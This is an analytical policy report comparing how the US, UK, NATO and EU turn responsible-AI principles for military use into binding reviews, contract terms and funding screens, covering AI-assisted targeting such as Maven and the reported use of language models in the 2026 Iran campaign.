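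In September 2023 the US Space Force told its staff to temporarily stop using web-based generative AI tools. The pause restricted software already in use, but the reason was data security. An official could describe it as "responsible AI", but a department that had never published AI principles would have had the same motive and might have done the same.

The third case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Neither cost nor poor performance explains the removal well. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that today's models are "simply not reliable enough". An argument much like the "reliable" principle did change a fielding decision, but the Pentagon replaced the supplier that made the argument.

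None of these cases involved officials refusing a weapon they wanted and recording a principle as the reason, though classified files could contain such a refusal.

### Targeting software does not need the review

The senior review was written for weapons that choose their own targets, but the US military's best-known uses of AI in combat are in software that helps people choose targets. One example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and was built by the software company Palantir. It combines imagery and other intelligence on one screen and can suggest targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked the results.

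As long as a person selects each target, such software doesn't make a weapon autonomous. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to identify possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them and rank them. If the software is separate from the weapon, the directive may not apply at all.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this is out of date. It proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole "AI-enabled kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system. That definition would cover the decision that matters most to a civilian near the target. If software puts a farm truck on a strike list and an officer approves it after a glance, the software has had more influence on the outcome than the missile's guidance system.

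The drawback is the number of reviews, because three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can examine a few new weapons a year, but targeting software may change every month. They would either delay useful corrections or approve whatever their staff sent them. A workable version would probably need lower-level review for routine updates and senior review when software starts to recommend targets instead of only labelling objects.

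Neither of the two binding documents that give the principles the most force would cover a language model that suggests targets to an officer. Such a model is not an autonomous weapon, so it needs no senior review, and it is generative AI, which the test manual of December 2024 excludes. The principles still apply to it, because they cover all the department's AI.

The suppliers' limits would not cover it either. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons and the one in OpenAI's contract, which refers to Directive 3000.09, do not apply when a person chooses each target.

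### What is known about Iran

American forces reportedly used language models for this purpose in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Much of the public account comes from news reports that the Pentagon has not confirmed in detail, and some of the claims are better supported than others.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US defence agencies used Claude | Established | Findings of the district court in Anthropic's lawsuit |
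| The military used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 | Reported | News reports cited by the Congressional Research Service |
| Central Command used Anthropic's models in the Iran campaign, including for "target identification" | Reported | Wall Street Journal, March 2026, as cited by The Intercept |
| A language model was running inside a US autonomous weapon | Not publicly known as of April 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
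| Fully autonomous drones were in use | Reported | New York Times, August 2026, as cited by The Intercept |
| AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school | Unknown | Amodei said he did not know whether anyone used his company's tools |

"Target identification" could mean that an analyst asked a model to summarise reports about a building, to find every mention of a missile unit in a thousand documents, or to rank sites for attack. The first two speed up reading, and an error might be easy to spot. Ranking sites is closer to deciding whom to kill. The reports on Central Command do not establish which of these it did.

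The Intercept also notes that the use came after the ban on Anthropic. That doesn't necessarily mean officers disobeyed the ban, because Hegseth had given the military up to six months to move to other products. The Intercept does not identify the autonomous drones as American, so its account of them is not evidence about a US fielding decision.

According to The Intercept, an American air strike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. To blame AI, investigators would have to establish that software processed that target, that the people who approved the strike relied on the result, and that the mistake came from the software rather than, say, an old map. No public evidence establishes any of these. Amodei's answer is not evidence either way, because the district court found that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

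The Pentagon should be able to answer the question. If the department followed its "traceable" principle, an investigator could look up whether anyone had used a model on the school's location, which version it was and what it returned. If nobody kept those records, the principle failed where it mattered most. Publishing the answer, even without the underlying intelligence, would give outsiders one of the few ways to check.

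### The people who investigate civilian deaths

That investigation also requires staff. In 2022 Secretary Lloyd Austin adopted a plan to reduce civilian casualties. The plan added specialist staff at headquarters and commands and created a centre to study how strikes go wrong. In March 2025, according to press reports, the Pentagon under Hegseth moved to close the main policy office and the centre, although Congress had written the centre into law.

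These posts were not part of the AI policy, and cutting them did not breach any of the five principles, but the principles depend on the work the staff did. Before development, reviewers must verify that a weapon's design accounts for the risk to people who are not targets, and they need evidence from past strikes to do so. After fielding, an analyst may never learn that the software mislabelled a truck unless somebody investigates the deaths that followed. With fewer investigators, fewer errors are found, which could make both the software and the strikes look better than they are.

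The cuts did not necessarily cause the deaths at the school. Civilian-harm specialists advise commanders but do not control strikes, and American forces killed civilians by mistake when the programme was fully staffed. The cuts most clearly weaken the department's ability to find out why strikes kill civilians.

### Can a directive work without refusing anything?

Defenders of the directive could argue that it shapes weapon designs before they reach review, so a search for refusals would miss its effect. CSIS called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". A programme manager who expects months of work and three possible vetoes has a strong reason to design a semi-autonomous weapon instead. On this view, the absence of reviews up to 2019 is a sign that the directive succeeded.

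This is plausible, and a programme that adds a communications link to avoid a review gives up some military value. Autonomous weapons are most useful where an enemy jams communications, and a drone that needs an operator to choose each tank also needs a working link.

However, the lack of reviews is weak evidence that the directive deterred programmes, because it could also be explained by the immaturity of the technology and by exemptions that covered most of what the services wanted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of seeing no reviews was 90% if the directive deterred programmes and 60% if it did not. An observer who was initially 50% confident that it deterred programmes should be only 60% confident after seeing no reviews.

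Many officers would ask for an operator's approval even without the directive, because a weapon that roams a valley may attack friendly vehicles.

Avoiding the review may not require much change in how a weapon is used. Suppose a drone swarm finds 50 vehicles and asks an operator to confirm all of them within a minute, which leaves just over a second for each. The programme could argue that the weapon is semi-autonomous because a person selects every target. The directive requires "appropriate" judgement but sets no minimum time for it.

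The department's files might already contain better evidence. Programmes are supposed to record why their weapons do not need a review. An auditor with the right clearances could compare those records with earlier designs and look for a weapon that lost an autonomous mode, or gained an approval step, because of the directive. If the engineers had objected that the change made the weapon less effective, ordinary good practice would be unlikely to explain it. Even then, the change would be partly due to the 2012 directive, which predates the principles by more than seven years.

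The deterrent may also be weakening. An expert told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision makes it easier to develop autonomous weapons. Clearer rules help responsible programmes seeking approval, but they also remove some of the uncertainty that deterred other programmes.

The principles face a larger test in the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's drone programmes together. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Its planners want it to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems, and they noted that the Secretary could delegate existing powers to it if Congress did not pass a law in time. Owen West, who is in charge of setting it up, is on leave from running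 the Defense Innovation Unit, whose staff wrote the ethics worksheets for suppliers.

The current directive would apply to the new command as it does to the rest of the department. If the command wants drones that choose their own targets, it will have to submit them for review, get a waiver or design them to qualify for an exemption. Congress is due to hear about approvals and waivers, so its defence committees should be able to see which route the command takes, provided the updated directive keeps the review.

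## Has the UK turned its principles into working requirements?

The UK has turned its principles into requirements for its own staff, but only partly into requirements for suppliers. JSP 936, the directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to almost all the AI that British forces develop or buy, so it covers far more than the American senior review of autonomous weapons. It also names who must approve a system at each level of ethical risk. But in 2026 the ministry's standard contract conditions still did not match the directive, and there seems to be no public case of officials stopping or changing a system because of it.

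### From a policy paper to a directive

When the principles came out in 2022, CDEI wrote that an ethical framework would have to cover a system's whole life, "from procurement to development to deployment". The Ministry of Defence had circulated JSP 936 internally by May 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and published it six months later.

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) defines "must" as marking a compulsory step and "should" as marking recommended good practice.

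Its first example of AI within its scope is software that detects and identifies objects for surveillance, which is exactly what the drone classifier does. The scope also includes decision-support tools and language models for human resources, but excludes web search engines, predictive text on phones and low-risk office tools.

The directive therefore ought to cover Britain's planned "digital targeting web", a £1 billion project to connect sensors and weapons. General Sir Richard Barrons, a co-author of the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July 2026 that it would help with "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems" (quoted in Drone Wars UK, *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, 2026). The American senior review would not normally cover the project.

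The ministry softened the directive in a cover note that calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Under the note, a team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. It can also "tailor" the requirements if it assesses and manages the extra risk. This was a sensible way to introduce rules before the tools were ready, but it makes a breach harder to identify. If an inspector found that nobody had tested the classifier in snow, the team might present a plan to test it next year. The directive also sets no penalty for ignoring it.

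The directive also does not ban any type of system. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than on what the job is. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team can find an acceptable way. Officials who follow this reasoning will mostly change systems and seldom refuse them, so the number of refusals alone would be a poor measure of the directive's effect.

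### Who has to approve what

Every team that develops or uses AI must assess its ethical risks at the start, and again if a change in the project's scope or outputs alters the risk. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describes a two-stage toolkit that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory wrote for this. In the first stage, the team uses a five-question template, question sheets on the principles and a library of past cases to list benefits, risks and possible remedies. If a risk scores medium or higher, the team moves to the second stage and consults specialists and the people involved. It records the risks and remedies in a log.

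The team then combines the likelihood and impact of the risks into one of five ratings, which determines who has to approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or agency responsible, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers "by exception" |

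A cheap project can therefore go to a senior committee that normally sees only expensive ones. But even a "critical" rating does not automatically involve an elected politician.

AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention, as does AI in "novel and contentious" applications. If the ethical risk is high enough to need approval at the top of the ministry, the team must also refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which writes the ministry's AI policy.

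Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who ensures that its projects have proper checks. The ministry had appointed 18 by September 2024. Each organisation's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

The strongest rule concerns systems that go wrong. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the organisation must safely halt development or deployment until it can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable limits, including ethical ones, must be taken out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it. This goes further than the off switch in the American "governable" principle.

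### The drone classifier under British rules

Suppose the British Army wants the drone classifier. The ratings in this example are invented, but the steps follow the directive.

1. The team identifies the Army's RAISO, takes legal advice and lists everyone the software could affect. The list has to include the drivers of the vehicles it labels.
2. The team defines the conditions in which the classifier will work, such as altitude, terrain and weather, and sets performance targets for them. If the conditions include snow, the tests must too. They must also use images that are separate from the training images.
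3. The team finds that the worst risk is a farm truck labelled as a military one, and rates it "major". It then adds snow tests and has an analyst check the original image each time. The remaining risk is "moderate", so the Army can approve the project itself.
4. Once the classifier is in use, the unit monitors its accuracy and checks that the footage still matches the approved conditions.
5. A year later, the unit wants to send the labels straight to strike planners. The team has to assess the risks again. The new rating is "major", so the Army can no longer approve the project alone.

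The last step is where the directive adds most. The American principles give nobody that job.

The third step is the weakest because the rating depends on the risk that remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended". A team can therefore lower the level of approval it needs by promising a careful analyst. Suppose the drones film 10,000 civilian vehicles a month and the software labels 2% of them, or 200, as military. If the team promises an analyst who catches 95% of these errors, the approval would assume that 10 get through each month, even though a tired analyst who catches 70% would let 60 through.

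This is a realistic worry. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the strike on an Iranian school and found, as quoted by Drone Wars UK, that some personnel expected the Maven targeting system to "flag stale information". If the safety case depends on people to catch errors that they expect the software to catch, the remaining risk is higher than the rating suggests.

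The team also does its own scoring. The directive recommends but does not require an ethics manager and an independent check for large or risky projects. Outsiders can't easily judge the scoring because the toolkit is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies the ministry's AI ethics training cards.

### The ministry's account of its first year

The main evidence on what happened next is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), which summarises the RAISOs' first statements. It is the ministry's account of itself, based on statements from the organisations whose work it describes. It includes only a few quotations from those statements.

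The ministry concluded that its implementation of responsible AI was "at a formative stage". Several organisations had updated their internal policies because of JSP 936, and some had built its requirements into checks they already ran. Others had adapted the central guidance to their own work. A minority said they were not yet using AI.

Over half of the organisations had introduced training and guidance on AI ethics, though this does not show that any system changed. The report lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, so if all of them answered, at least nine had introduced training and guidance and up to eight had not. Some of those eight may have had little need for it, since the list includes the Oil and Pipeline Agency as well as the Army.

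The biggest problem, which came up in every statement, was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Without them, an organisation can't judge whether a supplier's evidence is any good. The ministry also reported "a pressing need for more consistent contract terms", and warned that organisations might otherwise duplicate work and frustrate suppliers. In response, it encouraged RAISOs to work with commercial staff on terms that reflect its expectations, but set no deadline and assigned nobody to write a standard clause.

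These admissions are more credible than the praise, because a ministry has little reason to invent weaknesses. The report also claims that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity" across the organisations, but readers can't check this because it doesn't give the number of AI systems in use, assessments completed or projects at each risk rating. It also doesn't describe any system that a team halted, restricted or redesigned. A table of ratings would reveal few military secrets and would show whether teams ever refer projects to a decision-maker outside their own organisation.

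According to the report, RAISOs do not test or certify systems. Their role is "strategic and facilitative", and the officials who run the projects make most decisions on risk. A RAISO is like a company's head of safety, who can require a procedure but is not on site to see whether staff follow it.

JSP 936 includes a small requirement that documents and images state clearly if AI helped to produce them. Drawing on a 2026 freedom of information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the software produces. This is not necessarily a breach, since a label on each document would satisfy the rule, and the directive exempts low-risk office tools. But without a central record, the ministry would struggle to check whether staff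 add the labels.

### The handbook and the Model Arena

Some of the missing tools arrived in 2026. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, published a handbook for people who build, buy or supply AI systems. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, a summary for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon, describes its main contents:

- a template for a model card;
- a system card, which covers the whole system in which the model runs;
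- a map of the evidence that a team needs at each stage, and of who should hear about a problem.

For the classifier, the model card might record that the training images came mostly from deserts. The system card would show that labels go to an analyst's queue, not to strike planners. An official who later proposed a different use could see from the two cards what nobody had tested.

The section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote. Engineers therefore got their templates before the ministry had finished its advice on the questions the principles raise most directly, such as what level of harm is acceptable.

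The other new tool is the AI Model Arena, a secure platform where suppliers demonstrate their models on defence tasks. The Defence AI Centre developed it with the British AI company Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026) dates its launch to March 2026. According to Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement*, the platform can test up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, and its evaluations are meant to align with JSP 936.

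One of the Ministry of Defence's competitions, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, was for almost the same product as the drone classifier. It invited suppliers to show how well their models detect military objects, and offered to help improve the models with representative data and feedback from exercises.

This could give the "reliability" principle a direct effect on purchasing, because a supplier whose model fails in snow could lose to one whose model does not. That would happen only if the test images include snow and the result counts towards the choice. The four categories also leave out much of the UK's list of principles. Testers might find unfair errors under reliability if they looked for them, but testing the model alone can't show whether a tired analyst would notice a mistake or whether anyone is clearly responsible for the system.

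### Where the directive stops short of the contract

The fullest outside study of British defence purchasing is Di Cooke's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (CSIS, 2026). She found that JSP 936 and the ministry's recent reforms both point towards continuous checks on AI but "do not yet meet at the contract level".

Her clearest example is the ministry's standard contract conditions (DEFCONs). The conditions on intellectual property and technical data cover patents, designs and technical documents, but they were not written with training data or model weights in mind. The Army could therefore have a duty under JSP 936 to monitor the classifier and understand its weaknesses, but no standard right to see the images that would explain those weaknesses.

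Part of the cause is the directive's own wording. Teams "must" make a supplier demonstrate its competence, and someone "must" document where the training and test data came from. But the directive says only that contract conditions "should consider" securing access to data, algorithms and models. CSIS describes this as a requirement, although the directive defines "should" as a recommendation. A commercial officer therefore does not have to secure access, or even consider it.

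Monitoring has a similar problem. JSP 936 requires it "at an appropriate rate", and no standard term translates that into a frequency, a budget or a threshold. Cooke recommends that contracts:

- give the ministry specified rights over training data, model weights and test data;
- lodge copies with a neutral third party, in case the supplier fails or refuses access;
- set aside money for monitoring and retraining over the system's life;
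- state in advance what would trigger a decision to retrain, and who would make it.

The ministry already requires suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for contracts within that scheme's scope, and Cooke cites this as a precedent for certifying AI.

She examined policies and standard terms, not a sample of signed contracts, and some teams may have negotiated better terms. The RAISOs' complaint about inconsistent terms supports her conclusion, but her study draws on their report, so the two are not fully independent. Together, they make it likely that a British supplier's duties still depend on which office it deals with, much as in the United States.

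Faster purchasing makes it more urgent to settle data rights. In April 2026 the ministry opened a fast-track route meant to buy software, AI and off-the-shelf products in three months. Contracts above £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award, although that average includes ships and aircraft, so the comparison overstates the improvement. Three months still leaves little time to negotiate data rights from scratch. A standard clause would help most in these purchases, because an officer could add it without slowing them down.

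An officer buying AI without a standard contract clause needs to know what to ask for. The ministry has a training package called "How to buy AI", but CSIS doubts that current training can keep up with the number of purchases ahead. CSIS also cites a 2025 Commons Defence Committee inquiry, which found that AI experts had limited influence on decisions about what to buy.

The £900 million Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence framework is probably the largest test of the contract terms so far. Its 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized British companies, provide decision-support software for the Army's ASGARD programme. ASGARD aims to develop AI-enabled strikes, so its software is among the riskiest that JSP 936 covers. It is unclear whether the framework's terms cite JSP 936. CSIS describes the framework as a way to widen supplier access and reports no term that applies the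 directive.

The answer matters because companies on a framework normally compete for individual orders under shared terms. A clause on model cards and data rights in those terms would apply to all 26 suppliers. Without it, the Army would have to add the clause to each order. The directive would bind the Army's own staff either way, so a missing citation would mean that the contracts were weak, not that the programme was exempt.

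### An ethics panel without a vote

The Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. Members have included academics, a BAE Systems engineer and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against harmful weapons. The panel helped to write the five principles and has since commented on draft policies and the risk toolkit. But according to the ministry's page on it, the panel "does not have decision-making authorities" and is not a formal board. It cannot stop a project, and the ministry does not have to follow its advice.

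Its advice is sometimes pointed. In May 2024 the Ministry of Defence asked how it should handle AI in urgent operational purchases. The ministry's minutes record a warning that it would be "questionable" to trade away robustness and reliability for speed. Officials acknowledged at the same meeting that "Responsible AI is not free" and that the ministry had to budget for training and technical checks.

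Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) reported in August that the Ministry of Defence refused to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel, although the panel's independent members had repeatedly asked the ministry to be open. The group obtained papers under the Freedom of Information Act and published them. At the panel's next recorded meeting, on 15 September, the chair announced that the ministry would start publishing minutes, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). A House of Lords committee was investigating AI in weapon systems at the time, and the chair noted that interest in the panel was growing. The timing suggests that outside pressure worked, though we can't tell from it how much was due to the campaigners and how much to Parliament.

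The panel is supposed to meet several times a year. It met in February 2025, with some RAISOs observing, but did not meet again until 3 December. At that eleventh meeting, members told officials that the ministry could make more use of their advice by meeting them more often, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The ministry promised a schedule but had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. The nine-month gap covered a period of change at the ministry, including the Strategic Defence Review, a reorganisation and the RAISOs' first report.

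The panel's present status is unclear. Drone Wars UK wrote in 2026 that the ministry had replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group, whose members come from industry and universities, but the ministry's web page still describes the panel as active. If the new group has taken over, the ministry may have gained technical advice it badly needs but lost a forum where a critic of its weapons policy had a regular seat.

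### What Parliament asked for

Two parliamentary inquiries with different priorities have examined the ministry's AI policy. One, by a Lords committee, studied AI in weapons. The ministry says its reply to that committee explains the benefits, risks and harms of AI, including harm to civilians. The RAISO report assesses only how well the ministry is organised, not those harms.

The Commons Defence Committee was more concerned that Britain had too little defence AI. In its report, it called the sector "under-developed" and urged the Ministry of Defence to find gaps in data, infrastructure and skills, and to work with smaller suppliers. The RAISO report refers readers to the ministry's reply, which covers central guidance and assurance frameworks as well as training.

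Better skills would help with both sets of concerns, since the same expert can spot a promising model and a badly tested one. But neither inquiry published the figures missing from the RAISO report. There also seems to be no British counterpart to GAO's audit of October 2026. The annual statements should contain the evidence for such an audit, because the directive requires them to be auditable.

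### The policy refresh and the new taskforce

JSP 936 requires a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. In December 2025 officials told the ethics panel that they also wanted to update the wider 2022 policy because of advances in AI and the new defence review. They described this as a chance to reaffirm the principles. Panel members wanted case studies showing how teams had applied the principles, and suggested paying more attention to the risks of not using AI.

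Six months later, the defence secretary, the chief of the defence staff and other leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in a letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). The letter's main message is that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. A promise to develop a "legal and ethical framework" is the last of 11 actions under the heading "People and Culture", and the letter mentions neither JSP 936 nor the five principles. One promising step is to explore with the government's AI Security Institute how to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

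Unlike Hegseth's memo of January 2026, the letter doesn't redefine responsible AI or order staff to remove suppliers' limits. But it launched a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which somewhat resembles the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. The taskforce has £100 million and reports directly to the chief of the defence staff, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* (2026). Its priorities include intelligence analysis, military planning and drone swarms. The Ministry of Defence's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls".

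The announcement does not list those controls or mention a waiver of JSP 936. It could still conflict with the directive, which gives the investment committee as an example of who should approve a "major" ethical risk. If the taskforce can skip that committee for financial reasons, somebody else has to make the ethical decision. The taskforce sponsored the Model Arena competition for object detection, which is some evidence that it hasn't abandoned testing.

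Foreign data will also test these requirements. In August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). Under JSP 936, a RAISO must be satisfied that foreign data meets British policy, and a team must document where it came from. Records from a war zone may be incomplete, and someone will then have to decide whether to reject valuable data, restrict its use or accept the gaps in its records.

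Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry applies its policy. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, so transparency is the larger gap. The ministry could begin by publishing how many projects it rated "major" or above last year and what happened to them.

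## What have NATO, the European Union and other allies changed?

The European Union has gone furthest. In 2021 it wrote ethics checks into the law governing its defence research fund, so a project that fails them gets no money. NATO set up a review board for its principles and promised a certification standard, but it is unclear whether either affected the alliance's best-known AI purchase. The international declarations on military AI require less than the EU's law, and in 2026 the United States declined to endorse the latest one.

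### NATO's review board and its certificate

NATO ministers agreed the six principles in 2021, and the alliance created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022, according to *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters. In October 2022 NATO described the board as a "forum for Allies" and the "focal point" for its work on governing AI responsibly, phrases that don't suggest the board can refuse a system.

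The board's most practical project was a "user-friendly" certification standard to help companies and institutions check their AI and data projects against international law and NATO's values. The board met to start work on it in February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. It is unclear whether the board met that deadline.

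A shared certificate suits an alliance whose members mostly buy their own equipment. A company that sells a drone classifier to several of them may have to explain its training images to each ministry separately. With the certificate, it could explain them once, and a small ministry with few AI specialists could ask for the certificate.

But a certificate affects purchases only if buyers insist on it, as Britain does with Cyber Essentials for some contracts. Each NATO government would have to make the AI certificate compulsory itself. Even then, if the certificate covered only the company's procedures, a classifier that fails in snow could still be certified.

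### Maven in six months

NATO's principles had a more direct test in 2025, because the alliance itself was the buyer. On 25 March its technology agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of a NATO version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the software that helps American forces find targets. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) names the user as Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

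NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven AI system took six months from the statement of requirements, and NATO called it one of the fastest in its history (DefenseScoop, *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*). An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that speed "insane by defence standards", since software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy and is often out of date by then.

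The speed of the purchase does not show that anyone skipped an ethical check. NATO was buying a finished product, and a representative of its military headquarters told the defence publication Janes that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. If NATO collected those countries' results, it could have had better evidence of reliability than a new test would provide. Their experience is weaker evidence of traceability, because a satisfied user may still be unable to find out why the software suggested a particular building.

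NATO also bought Maven from Palantir without a competition, so no rival could win the contract by offering better records or broader audit rights. Palantir therefore had less reason to offer them.

After the software arrived at two headquarters, in Belgium and the Netherlands, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He wanted clear constraints on its use and care over the data going in and out. That attitude is sensible for a new tool, but it is hard to reconcile with a reliability principle that, like the American one, calls for well-defined uses.

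A list of approved uses written before the purchase would be good evidence that NATO had applied its principles. For example, NATO might have allowed staff to use Maven to summarise reports, but not to rank targets until after further tests. It is unclear whether NATO wrote such a list, or whether the review board examined the software. The purchase shows that NATO can buy AI quickly, but not whether its principles affected the terms.

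### What the EU will not pay for

The European Defence Fund pays groups of companies and research institutes, usually from at least three countries, to develop military technology together. It has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). The fund does not pay for producing weapons. National governments decide later whether to buy what it has helped develop.

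*Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) governs the European Defence Fund. It requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to reject any proposal that the Commission considers ethically unacceptable. It also bars funding to develop lethal autonomous weapons that could strike people "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the decision to attack.

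This bar is much firmer than a promise of "appropriate" judgement, but its wording leaves several gaps. The regulation's definitions do not include "meaningful human control". The words "the possibility for" suggest that a weapon could qualify if a person could control it, even if nobody normally would. The bar also applies only to strikes against humans.

*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, traces how the text developed. The Commission's first draft mentioned such weapons only in its preamble and left the question to future international law. The European Parliament then added a ban on funding weapons that select and attack "individual targets" without meaningful human control. The final version narrowed the ban to strikes against humans and added an exception.

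The change matters for a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds. Parliament's first version would have excluded such a drone from funding. Under the final text, its makers could argue that it is eligible because it strikes equipment, although most tanks have people inside. In the United States, senior officials would have to review the same drone before development.

The exception allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes", most obviously missile defence. But the regulation does not define "defensive" either. A gun that automatically fires at soldiers approaching a base is defensive in one sense, but it is also the kind of weapon the funding ban seems meant to exclude.

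All 27 member states voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek takes this as a sign that they consider the phrase legally workable. The regulation may also have been easier to accept because it limits only what the EU pays for. Governments can still use their own money to develop weapons the fund excludes, and according to the Commission, the fund accounts for only about 11% of defence research and development spending in the EU.

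The rule has at least lasted. European lawmakers amended the regulation in 2024 and again in December 2025, when they opened the fund to Ukraine, but did not change the ethics provisions either time. In the United States, by contrast, Hegseth changed the meaning of "responsible AI" with only a memo.

### How the screening works

The ethics check takes place before the Commission signs a grant. For a consortium (a group of applicants) that wanted money to develop the drone classifier, it would go roughly like this:

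1. The consortium assesses its own proposal. The questionnaire asks which functions of a weapon system are automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. For software that supports human decisions, like the classifier, applicants have to explain how people will keep meaningful control.
2. If the proposal raises ethical issues and is on the list for funding or the reserve list, the Commission screens it with the help of independent experts. They can clear it, clear it with conditions or withhold clearance.
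3. A proposal without clearance goes to a fuller ethics assessment.
4. The Commission writes any conditions into the funding agreement, or rejects the proposal if it is unacceptable.

The questionnaire therefore covers software that the American senior review normally leaves out. Some questions suit civilian technology better than weapons. For example, applicants must explain how they will make the role of AI clear to the people it affects, which is hard to imagine doing for someone the software has identified as a target.

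Proposals must meet a minimum ethics standard, but ethics is not among the regulation's main award criteria, which include innovation, competitiveness and cross-border cooperation. A consortium that tests its classifier in desert, forest and snow therefore gets no more credit for ethics than one that promises just enough to pass.

### 142 screenings and six full assessments

In the fund's first three rounds, from 2021 to 2023, the Commission screened 142 proposals and sent six of them, about 4%, to a full ethics assessment. It funded 162 projects from the same rounds. Its table on the ethics procedures does not show how many proposals received conditions or what happened to the six.

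Özlem Demirel, a member of the European Parliament, asked in June 2023 whether the Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable and had it changed, suspended or rejected. Almost ten months later, the Commission replied that it had not rejected any proposal with a conditional clearance, because the applicants had all carried out the recommendations or requirements while preparing their grant agreements. *The European Defence Fund* (Brunet, 2024), a critical report for the Delàs Centre for Peace Studies, reprints the reply.

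This answers only part of the question. Applicants with a conditional clearance know what they have to fix, so it is unsurprising that they fixed it. Demirel also asked about rejections in general, which would include proposals that failed to get even a conditional clearance, but the reply did not cover those.

Still, the answer is evidence that screening changed some proposals, though it is impossible to judge how much without seeing the conditions. A condition that the pilot can veto each target could change the design, while one that only required appointing an ethics adviser would leave the technology as it was.

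The European Commission told Parliament that the binding grant agreement for one project, EPIIC, contains ethical recommendations and conditions, but it did not say what the conditions were. EPIIC, which received €75 million, is developing cockpit technology that would let fighter pilots supervise drones. The Commission also said it monitors whether the project's AI complies with the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Another air combat project, EICACS, has to apply the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI at several stages and is writing guidance on how to validate AI functions in aircraft.

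EPIIC is stronger evidence than most of what the Pentagon has published about its contracts, because it connects a named military project to ethical terms in a signed agreement. But outsiders cannot tell whether the terms required more than a careful aircraft maker would have done anyway.

There is even less evidence on autonomous weapons. The Commission found 15% of proposals inadmissible or ineligible in 2021 and 10% in 2023, but those figures cover every reason, from missing documents to ownership. A company that knows about the rule is also unlikely to propose a weapon that plainly breaches it, so the rule could be keeping such weapons out of the fund without producing any rejections.

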